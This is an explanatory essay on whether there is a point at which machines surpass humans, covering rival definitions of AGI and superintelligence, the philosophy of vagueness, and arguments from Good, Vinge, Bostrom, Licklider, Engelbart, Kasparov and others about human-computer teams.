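# Is there a point at which machines surpass humans?

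## What it would mean for machines to surpass humans

Machines have long been better than people at some kinds of mental work. A pocket calculator beats any person at arithmetic, but nobody considers its invention the point at which machines surpassed humans. A lead in arithmetic is not enough, however large it is. *Machine Intelligence and Human Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up to a university lecture in Tokyo, gives the example of a 250-yen microcomputer that does 20 million additions a second.

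People who speak of machines surpassing humans mean something broader, and some of them say it has already happened. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as able as a person across most cognitive tasks. In November, after AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declared that the threshold had "clearly been crossed", though human researchers still set the agenda. But Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that Astra only did faster what he could do on his own.

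These people could agree on everything Astra can do. Much of their dispute is about what would count as surpassing humans. A *crossing point* is the time from which machines do better than humans on a stated comparison. Calculators passed one long ago. People disagree about whether any single crossing point is the one that matters.

### Choices behind the word "surpass"

Anyone who states a comparison has to make several choices.

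- **Tasks.** The comparison might cover arithmetic, all work that a person can do at a desk, or physical work as well.
- **Humans.** The machine's rival (the *comparator*) might be an average adult, the best specialist alive, or the whole of humanity working together.
- **Tools.** A mathematician with a pencil is a weaker rival than the same mathematician with a computer.
- **Cost and speed.** A machine might match an expert's answer at many times the expert's price, or in a fraction of the time.

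The date at which machines surpass humans depends on the task and on which humans they are compared with. Calculators surpassed unaided people at long division decades ago. But a calculator has no significant lead over a bookkeeper who has the same calculator, because it does nothing until someone presses the keys.

The bookkeeper's case shows why we need to compare three performances: the human alone, the machine alone, and the *human-computer team*, meaning one or more people working with one or more machines and judged by their joint result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it *augmentation* when the team does better than the human alone, and *synergy* when it does better than both the human alone and the machine alone.

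Suppose doctors reading scans are right 70 times in 100, a program is right 85 times, and doctors using the program are right 80 times. The program has augmented the doctors, but there is no synergy, because the hospital would get more correct readings from the program alone. If doctors using the program were right 90 times, there would be both augmentation and synergy. The first pattern is common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools the results of many experiments, found augmentation on average but not synergy.

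A machine can overtake people twice on the same task, first when it passes the unaided human and again when it passes the team. If the doctors score 80, the program has done both, but if they score 90, it has passed only the unaided doctors. Two people could then disagree about whether the program has surpassed doctors without either getting a fact wrong.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

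Three terms carry most of the public argument, and each of them builds in a different comparison.

The term AGI was first used to contrast with narrow AI, which does one job. Definitions now vary, but a typical one, from Google DeepMind, is AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Musser points out that generality and level of ability are separate, since pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate.

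A *superintelligence* is a machine far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2014. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage in which he describes several levels a machine might reach. It might first match an ordinary human baseline, later match the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and only after that become what he calls a strong superintelligence. A great deal of progress could separate these levels.

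The *singularity* is a supposed period of runaway technological change brought on by greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave this name to the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he accepted that people closely joined to computers might bring it about. An *intelligence explosion*, the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase from 1965, is the narrower idea of rapid growth in machine ability caused by machines improving machines. Someone could accept that machines will outdo people at nearly everything and still doubt that either would follow.

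### Four complaints

Critics often call the crossing point fuzzy or meaningless without explaining further. They could mean at least four different complaints, which everyday questions help to separate.

"When does dusk begin?" is *vague* because dusk has no sharp boundary. "When did the war end?" may be *ambiguous* because the speaker could mean the ceasefire or the treaty. "What is the largest whole number?" is *incoherent* because nothing could fit the description. "When did the car pass 77,777 kilometres?" has an exact answer, but the answer is *unimportant*.

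A speaker can resolve ambiguity, but not vagueness, by choosing a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "child", which can mean either somebody's offspring or a young person. A speaker can choose which of the two she means, but she can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, because the word has no such exact sense for her to pick.

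The term AGI is ambiguous. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, lists rival definitions. One requires a machine to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, another to acquire new skills efficiently outside its training data, and another to have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. Machine ability has risen unevenly, so machines may meet these definitions years apart. If it had risen smoothly, as from mouse to chimpanzee to human, a single system might have met them all at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away.

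Better measurements would not end such a dispute. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early model in 2023, both sides largely agreed on what the model did but argued about whether it counted. The announcements of September 2026 were no clearer about what counts. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had specified a definition or a test.

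*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more serious objection, that the phrase "human-level intelligence" is incoherent. Its reasons are that people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of adding abilities together and no fixed budget of resources. The paper concludes that the phrase makes "a sociological comparison" and defines nothing. But much of this argument lists details that the phrase leaves unspecified, and anyone who specifies them gets a comparison that can be true or false. To that extent, the argument shows that the phrase is ambiguous rather than incoherent.

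The charge has more force against people who decline to fill in the blanks because they want a boundary for intelligence as such. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that weights every type of task and gives a machine an overall score of 3.56. Another model, about as plausible, would give a very different score, and no fact about the world favours either. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes a more radical view from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. If Vallor is right, the phrase "the day machines exceed us in general intelligence" doesn't refer to any day, however carefully anyone measures.

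A separate objection is that reaching such a point would be unimportant. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay from AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb had clearly worked, and it quickly affected the war and world politics. The essay argues that if a company declared it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on, because new technologies take decades to spread through an economy. It concedes that machines that improve themselves could bring sudden change, but adds that definitions of AGI do not capture that ability, so a machine might qualify as AGI without being able to improve itself, and vice versa.

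So the sharpness of a line doesn't determine whether it matters. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) imagines a council that charges somebody with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. The accused denies that it was a heap, and a large fine may depend on whether it was. Similarly, AGI was once a trigger in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Brockman said that it no longer is, in remarks reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), and he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the same briefing.

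### Vagueness and the heap

In ordinary speech, "vague" means unspecific, but philosophers use it for words that have borderline cases. In the strict sense, a borderline case is one that no inquiry could settle. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a chart of weight for height. The concept, rather than her methods, is the source of her doubt only if every possible method would leave the question open.

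The classic difficulty with such words is the sorites or heap paradox, which tradition credits to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out as a chain:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, then three do not, and so on up to a million.
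4. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion is absurd. The argument also works in reverse: if a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never destroys a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

The same chain of reasoning applies to machines. Take a list of 10,000 tasks. A machine that beats people at only one of them has not surpassed humanity. If beating people at some number of tasks is not enough, one more task cannot make the difference, so a machine that beats people at all 10,000 has not surpassed humanity either. The argument also works in reverse. If a machine that beats people at all 10,000 has surpassed humanity, and one task fewer cannot make the difference, then a machine that beats people only at arithmetic, such as a pocket calculator, has surpassed humanity too.

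Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument is defective in both directions. It does not show that vague words apply to nothing. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, observes that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, although nothing in the concept of baldness fixes an exact number of hairs. Similarly, "machines have surpassed humans" was clearly false of the computers of 1950, and it would be clearly true of machines that beat the best human teams at everything. Toner compares AGI to a cloud. People could usefully point at it from far away despite its blurred edge, but today's systems are inside it.

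A vague term can have a gradual boundary instead of a sharp one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* models "tall", said of a man, this way. In its model, the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a man counts as tall is the chance that his height exceeds the threshold, which is about 16% at 175 centimetres, 50% at 180, 84% at 185 and 98% at 190. If the point at which machines surpass humans were merely vague, the claim that they had done so would go from plainly false to plainly true over a stretch of years, with no single day on which it changed.

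The comparison with heaps is limited because a heap paradox needs a single dimension that can change in small steps, such as grains, hairs or centimetres. The machine version above has one only because it counts tasks and treats them all as equal. Without some such decision, the cases can't be put in order, and the first problem is ambiguity or incoherence rather than vagueness.

### Is there a hidden sharp boundary?

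Philosophers disagree about what is really there in the blurred region.

Defenders of the *epistemic theory*, including Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries but that nobody can know where they lie. On this view, one particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap. Williamson argues that we can't know which one because the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how people are disposed to use the word, which nobody could survey. The theory leaves ordinary logic unchanged, but even its supporters grant that it is hard to believe.

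*Supervaluationists* say that speakers have never settled the word's exact meaning. They count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Every such way of making "heap" precise puts a cut-off somewhere, so it is true that there is a cut-off. But no single number is the cut-off on all of them, so it is not true of any particular number that the cut-off falls there. Critics find it odd that "some number is the boundary" should be true when there is no number of which it is true to say that it is the boundary.

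In *degree theories*, truth ranges from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true, and "this is a heap" becomes truer with each added grain. The usual objection is that this replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, such as the line between statements true to degree 0.32 and those that are truer. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury argued that repeating a bad idea in this way does not improve it.

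*Contextualists* think that the boundary shifts with the situation of the person judging. On one version, someone who works along the row and switches from "not a heap" to "heap" also becomes willing to call the last few piles she passed heaps, so she never finds two neighbours on opposite sides of the line. Critics reply that this explains how speakers behave but doesn't solve the paradox. More drastically, some philosophers accept the paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. They have to explain how people use such words successfully every day.

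These theories differ less than they seem to for somebody trying to date the point at which machines surpass humans. Only the epistemic theory straightforwardly implies a first day, and on that theory nobody could know which day it was. People can still draw a line for a particular purpose, as a court or the parties to a contract might. The entry on vagueness suggests judging such a line by its simplicity, its fit with existing usage and its fruitfulness, because nobody could check whether it is true.

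### The three positions

Some hold that an important crossing point would come when machines become better than people at intellectual work in general, including designing machines. Good and Vinge argued that machines would then drive further progress at a pace that leaves people far behind.

Others reply that people use computers, so the fair comparison is between a machine and a person using one. Each improvement in the computer also improves what the person and computer can do together, which is always at least as much as the machine can do alone.

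A different objection is that ability has many dimensions, and that machines have a *jagged profile*, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. On this view, machines surpass humans at different times on different tasks, and there is no neutral way to weight the tasks to get a single date.

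## The case that there is a crossing point

Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the case for a crossing point in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

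Good compared the machine with one man at a time, and his definition does not mention the man's tools. It is therefore unclear whether the machine has to beat a clever man with a pencil, a computer, or an earlier ultraintelligent machine.

The definition is clearer about tasks. The machine has to outperform people at all of them, so calculators and chess programs don't qualify. In a remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good says machines have the advantage in routine calculation and people have it in imagination; an ultraintelligent machine would need both advantages.

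Requiring machines to beat people at every task avoids the problem of how to weight the tasks, because a machine that is ahead on all of them is ahead under any weighting. The crossing point is then the date when machines pass people on the last task. If there were only three tasks, and machines passed people on them in 2000, 2020 and 2060, the crossing point would be 2060.

Taken literally, though, Good's definition excludes every possible machine. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so nothing can far surpass a competent person at that game. Yudkowsky (2016) avoids this problem in *Superintelligent* by requiring that, in each area of thought, the machine either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform so well that improvement is impossible.

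### Vinge's two routes

Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, had a broader threshold in mind. In his 1993 essay he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves.
- Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
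- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He wrote that most people who imagined superhuman intelligence were thinking of an AI project. He also described a second route, *intelligence amplification*, in which better networks and interfaces extend the people who use them. He thought this route was probably much easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

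Vinge's threshold does not require a machine that is separate from people. A person joined closely enough to a computer could be the first to cross it. This would still be a crossing, because that person would surpass people who had not been amplified. One of Vinge's reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge saw better computers for people as one way to reach the threshold, so the fact that people use computers is not an objection to his argument.

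It is hard to say what would count as reaching such a broad threshold. In an email discussion with Finney (1998) and others, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than any before. The economist Robin Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge recalled that a listener at a 1982 conference thought one version, in which society and its technology grow into a single superhuman organism, had happened centuries earlier.

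### Bostrom's superintelligence

Bostrom's (1998) definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excludes that version. It describes an intellect far cleverer than the best human brains "in practically every field", and Bostrom counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Because of the word "practically", a machine could meet the definition and still be worse than humans at a few things. Like Vinge, Bostrom left open what the intellect would be made of. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

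But he ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he denied that they are intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for instance. Damien Sullivan had argued the opposite in the discussion with Finney, saying that Western companies already act as superintelligences because they make things, such as a Boeing 747, that reportedly no one person fully understands.

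Bostrom later described superintelligences as intellects far ahead of "the best current human minds" in a wide range of very general kinds of thinking. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher and critic of Bostrom, noted that Bostrom concedes this is vague. According to Wilks, the definition includes the wide range to exclude machines that excel only at narrow tasks. Because the comparison is with "current" minds, a machine would only have to beat the minds of today, even if people became much cleverer over the next century.

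*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. It defines "AGI" as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts using 2010-level technology on virtually all tasks. A system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between the two. It would already be superhuman in one sense, since no individual is an expert in everything.

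### Tasks on which machines have already won

Supporters can first point out that machines have already surpassed humans at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Both are superhuman at their one task. No one now argues that humans are still the best chess players, though people may disagree about the exact date on which machines overtook them.

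Genewein and colleagues list several examples from 2026, which cover a wider range of work than earlier ones. AI systems proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. AI systems also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

These cases don't show that machines will ever surpass people in general, which is why Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold from superintelligence. Supporters also need a reason to expect machines to keep surpassing people at one task after another, and to stay ahead.

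### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Proponents base the case for a crossing point on the differences between computers and brains. Good (1962) noted some of these in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, before he wrote his famous definition. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. He also pointed out that the members of a human committee have to communicate through slow speech, while machines could link up and act as one. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

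Genewein and colleagues give a fuller list. All six of their advantages grow as computers become more powerful.

| Advantage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. |
| Processing speed | More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once. |
| Memory | A system can hold far more in mind than a person, and can memorise large parts of the internet. |
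| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running. |
| Exact copying | An operator can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and can pause, back up or restore it. |
| Shared experience | Copies can pass on what they have learned directly, without putting it into words. |

Copying may be the easiest of these advantages to underrate. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If an artificial researcher existed, someone with many computers could probably increase the number of copies running 20-fold within hours by pausing the computers' other work, or within weeks by installing new machines.

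The supply of computing power has also grown quickly. The team estimates that each year computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI programs threefold. Together these multiply to a little over 11-fold a year, which the team rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the total by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people on Earth. The team stresses that nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

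Genewein and colleagues argue that faster computers widen the gap between AI systems and people because AI systems benefit disproportionately. People can use faster computers to collect and process more data, but they still can't read any faster, and a scientist still can't copy what she knows into a thousand colleagues overnight.

Speed and ease of copying don't by themselves show that machines will surpass humans, since a pocket calculator has both and surpasses people only at arithmetic. Vinge called a mind like ours running at high speed *weakly* superhuman, and a mind better in kind *strongly* superhuman. A human-like mind running a million times faster would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. But Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

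Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by one of them, Alexander Lerchner, that current AI systems, which are trained on human writing, can recombine human concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones. Their superiority would then come entirely from speed and memory. The team still think a very large group of such systems might reach superintelligence even if no single system could, much as a research institute can do what no single researcher can.

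Another limit is that even a system that can design a medical trial in a second has to wait for the patients to get better. A hardware advantage is also little help in predicting dates. In 1962, Good wrongly guessed that his machines would arrive in 1978.

Machines' advantages in speed, memory and copying matter most once a machine has roughly human abilities in every area. They would then apply to everything it could do, and it would be surprising if the machine stopped at the human level. These advantages are much weaker evidence that a machine will acquire those abilities.

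### A blurred edge between very different states

People who believe there is a crossing point can accept that nobody will ever find exactly where it is, because two conditions can differ enormously even if the boundary between them is fuzzy. No particular number of residents turns a village into a city, but the difference between a hamlet of 300 people and Tokyo is still clear enough to guide a government deciding where to build an underground railway.

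Genewein and colleagues rely on this idea when they leave their definitions coarse. They treat intelligence as a continuum, following a formal measure that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks. They argue that they don't need exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, as long as the two differ significantly.

People can disagree about exactly where AGI and superintelligence begin and still agree that the two are far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that reasonable people put the start of AGI anywhere from 90 to 110 on some scale of ability, and the start of superintelligence anywhere from 900 to 1,100. The two are then at least 790 points apart. Someone who wants to know how machines might get from one to the other, or how different the world would be afterwards, can ignore a 20-point disagreement about where AGI starts, though it would matter a great deal to someone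 with a contract that paid out at 100.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fuzzy boundary makes the idea meaningless. But it supports only the claim that there are two very different states, not that the change between them can be dated. If machines went from 110 to 900 in an afternoon, people would remember the date, and for most purposes the blurred boundary wouldn't matter. If they took forty years, there might be no date to remember. Vinge expected something close to the sudden change, with the old rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes may be more likely than a single great change when AGI arrives.

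They also doubt that people would easily recognise a superintelligence. It would not stand out if its owners gave it only mundane tasks. Testing it properly against their definition would mean comparing it with large organisations of experts for years, which is impractical, and nobody yet has a good test of *general* ability above the human level.

### The premises that critics reject

Critics can grant that machines have won at Go and that digital minds have real advantages. But those who say that ability has many dimensions reject the single scale that the 790-point gap depends on. Supporters can instead use Good's definition, which needs no scale because the machine outperforms humans at everything. That works only once machines surpass humans at all or nearly all tasks. Until then, whether machines have surpassed humans can still depend on how much each task counts.

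A machine might be far beyond people in an important way without ever meeting Good's definition. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a "quality superintelligence" that can do intellectual work people can't do in practice. It need not be better or faster than people at the things they can do. A machine that wasn't better at those things would fail a test that required it to outperform people at everything, but many people would still say it had surpassed them.

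Other critics reject treating people and their machines as separate. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who objected to picturing superintelligence as a machine that takes in information and acts on its own. He preferred to see it as a collective system that includes people and the natural world. He argued that separating digital systems from people makes them less useful, and also dangerous, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

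Weyl's argument is mainly about what engineers ought to build, so it leaves open whether a separate machine could outperform people. A more direct challenge to Good is that his clever man is allowed to use the machine too, and so need never do worse than it.

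## The case that people with computers stay ahead of computers

If Good's clever man may use the best computer, each improvement in computers also makes him harder to surpass. Several writers have concluded that machines need never surpass people. The engineers and scientists who first described partnerships between people and computers made a weaker claim, and one of them expected machines to surpass people eventually.

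### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed coupling people and computers so tightly that they would think together. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means a close partnership between two different kinds of organism. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, whose larva feeds inside the fig.

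In 1957 he kept a record of what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds.

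In the partnership he imagined, people would set goals, propose hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would calculate, plot graphs and test models. He predicted that the pair would do intellectual work much better than a person alone. He also hoped it would handle data in ways that no computer of his day could approach, but he did not predict that it would beat every future computer.

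Licklider thought machines might well come to outdo the brain at most of what people considered their own work, and he suggested "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected the partnership between people and computers to matter during "a fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, then added that the 15 might be 10, which would have ended half a century ago, or 500, which would leave centuries to go.

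The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, also takes the paper to mean that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth planning for. The paper therefore doesn't support the view that people with computers will stay ahead for good.

### Engelbart's pencil and brick

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart argued that anyone who works effectively in a modern society is already "augmented". He listed four things that extend a person's basic abilities: artifacts, language, methods and training. Someone with an equally good brain but none of our background could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library.

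To find out how much depends on a tool, Douglas Engelbart made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, and he had to write larger when he hurried. He asked what would have become of commerce, government and careful argument if people had never had anything better to write with.

He also imagined a better tool, a computer that an architect calls his "clerk" and uses to design a building on a screen. The architect chooses the layout, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight into drivers' eyes between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

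Engelbart wanted to amplify the intelligence of the whole system of a person with tools, language, methods and training, not the person's native intelligence. This makes the unaided person seem a strange standard for judging machines, since nobody designs buildings unaided. But Engelbart set no minimum for the person's share of the work, so his account would still cover a system in which the computer did nearly everything.

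Engelbart recommended that researchers pursue the quickest gains first and use them to help find the next ones. Good's intelligence explosion, proposed three years later, relied on similar feedback, but with machines doing the designing. Engelbart expected people to remain part of the system, though he did not argue that they would always be better than a computer working alone.

### Partners with different strengths

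People with computers can stay ahead of computers alone only if the people keep adding something. The usual reason to expect they will is that people and computers are good at different things.

MIT Technology Review's *Melding Mind and Machine* (1997) illustrates the difference with two games. In the Game of 15, two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because the nine digits fit into a three-by-three square in which every line adds up to 15. People find the Game of 15 hard and noughts and crosses easy, because they see lines at a glance but are slow at sums. A computer typically treats both games in much the same way. The author felt that a person and a calculator were stronger together than either was alone, and saw no likelihood of machines surpassing people in the foreseeable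 future.

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, tried to combine human and computer strengths. His *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes games in which people and computers played as partners, a pairing that chess players came to call a centaur. His best-known lesson, in a passage reproduced in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), came from a tournament that two amateurs with three computers won against grandmasters who also had computers. He concluded that a good way of working with the machines mattered more than the player's strength.

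Others extended this idea well beyond chess. Munkittrick (2011), in *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, inferred that a human with a computer is far superior to either alone, and predicted that people and computers would gradually merge instead of the usual singularity. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM was sure that "Kasparov's Law" held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation". A tournament using the chess programs of one period is weak evidence for such a general law. Kasparov himself wrote that computers' superiority over unaided players had always been "just a matter of time".

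Kenneth Regan, a chess master who studies the theory of computation, makes a more theoretical version of the case in *Human-Computer Complementarity*. He describes people as "shallow but broad" and computers as "deeper but narrow". He compares the brain to a circuit with many units side by side but only a few layers, which can take in a lot at once but cannot follow a long chain of steps. A conventional computer can follow a very long chain but does few things at each step. A chess master therefore recognises patterns and calculates a few moves ahead, while a program searches millions of possible continuations.

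Regan admits that the contrast is crude, but expects the difference to last for decades. He writes that "singularity", to him, means the end of that difference. He therefore allows for a possible crossing point, but places it at the time when people can no longer add anything to computers, which is a harder test for machines than beating an unaided person.

His own paper also contains a reason to doubt that the difference will last. He mentions that "human-style" deep learning, which recognises patterns by passing data through layers of simple units, had recently become prominent. A machine that recognises patterns as people do and calculates as computers do has both strengths. People might still be better at some part of the work, but pointing out that computers are narrow doesn't establish that.

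### Two arguments that sound alike

Hirokazu Nishio titled his 2017 Tokyo lecture "Will Computers Surpass Humans? When will they surpass us?" and told the audience that the question was strange. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Intelligence* he explained that people who use computers improve as computers do, so it is not useful to ask when a computer will overtake a flesh-and-blood person. Some of the audience had taken him to mean that computers would never surpass humans.

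The misunderstanding was a natural one, because two arguments begin from the same observation. One of them is the *moving-baseline argument*:

1. People use computers in their mental work.
2. When computers improve, so does the work of the people who use them.
3. A comparison is useful only if it allows people the tools they actually have.
4. Therefore there is no point in comparing a computer with an unaided person.

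The other is the *dominance argument*:

1. A human-computer team includes the machine, so it has the machine's answer.
2. The team can hand in that answer unchanged.
3. The team does so whenever it has nothing better.
4. Therefore the team never does worse than the machine alone.

The moving-baseline argument can fail while the dominance argument succeeds, or the reverse, because the first is about which comparison is worth making and the second is a prediction about how one comparison will turn out.

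The imaginary doctors read 70 scans in 100 correctly by themselves and 80 with a program that gets 85 right on its own. The program has raised the baseline, and a hospital that already gives it to its doctors has good reason to compare it with doctors who use it. But those doctors still do worse than the program alone. They could always submit its answer, but they overrule it too often, so the third premise of the dominance argument is false.

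Whether a comparison is useful depends on the decision somebody has to make. A bookkeeper with a reliable calculator can copy down every result, so she need never do worse than the calculator at arithmetic. But if a firm's clerks still do their sums by hand and the firm is deciding whether to buy calculators, it needs to know how a calculator compares with an unaided clerk. That comparison is pointless according to the moving-baseline argument.

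The moving-baseline argument also does not establish how far ahead the team is. Suppose a computer's score on some test rises from 40 to 95, and the score of people using it rises from 70 to 96. The people have improved by 26 points, but their lead over the computer has shrunk from 30 points to one, and the next computer might eliminate it.

Nishio thought it more instructive to ask whether computers would surpass people in *all* intellectual abilities, and he said he did not know the answer. The tasks that machines have not yet mastered are probably the hardest for them, so progress on the last few might be slow. There may also be less money in them. AlphaGo attracted enormous attention by beating people at Go, but a company whose program later beat people at an equally difficult game would get much less publicity for the same expense.

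Nishio (2014) had also noticed a problem with the dominance argument. In *Will computers no longer be able to beat augmented humans?*, he pointed out that a system made of several parts tends to lose efficiency where the parts join. His example was packet routing, which directs small bundles of data across a network. A person who had to look at each bundle would only add delay, so the team could still copy the machine's answer but would deliver it late.

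Even where the dominance argument works, it shows only that the team does at least as well as the machine. A team that copies every answer from the machine will always tie with it. To stay ahead, the people need strengths that the machine lacks, and whether they have any depends on how good the machine is.

### Counting tools as part of human ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reject what they call "a biological conception of human abilities". They think human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, and they count AI among those tools. On this view, an advance in AI can make people more capable as well as AI.

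They were replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written that evolution on the African savanna put no particular pressure on people to be the best possible forecasters, so there was little reason to think they had reached the limit. The two answered that biology was the wrong place to look for that limit. Nobody would expect someone from the savanna, brought to the present, to predict an election. Modern forecasters can do better because they have polls, data and training.

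This goes further than saying that a person with tools is the useful comparison, because it counts tools as part of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If human ability includes every machine that people control, then by definition no machine under human control can exceed it, but a translator could still lose all their customers to such a machine.

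Their predictions are narrower. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams of people with "simple automated tools". They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that computing speed helps much less in forecasting than in chess, because good teams already get nearly everything out of the available data.

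Both predictions could turn out to be wrong, and *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal of Narayanan and Kapoor's views, disputes them both. But the forecasting prediction is easy to test only because the human forecasters have simple tools. If they could also consult the AI and copy its answers, it might never beat them, however good it became. Narayanan and Kapoor have to exclude some tools to make a prediction that evidence could refute.

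Another objection is that using a tool does not always improve the user. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses the view that a calculator helps people get the right answer when they multiply without making them better at mathematics, because it does the calculation for them. Proponents of this view distinguish enhancements, which change how well a person functions, from tools that are merely useful.

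Kasparov argued that chess programs affect how well people play, whereas cars do not help people run faster. He therefore thought it was a bad analogy when some people remarked, after his defeat, that we still hold footraces although cars are faster. Training against a strong program makes a child a better player even after the program is switched off, but copying its moves does not. The same software can therefore raise human ability or replace it, depending on how people use it.

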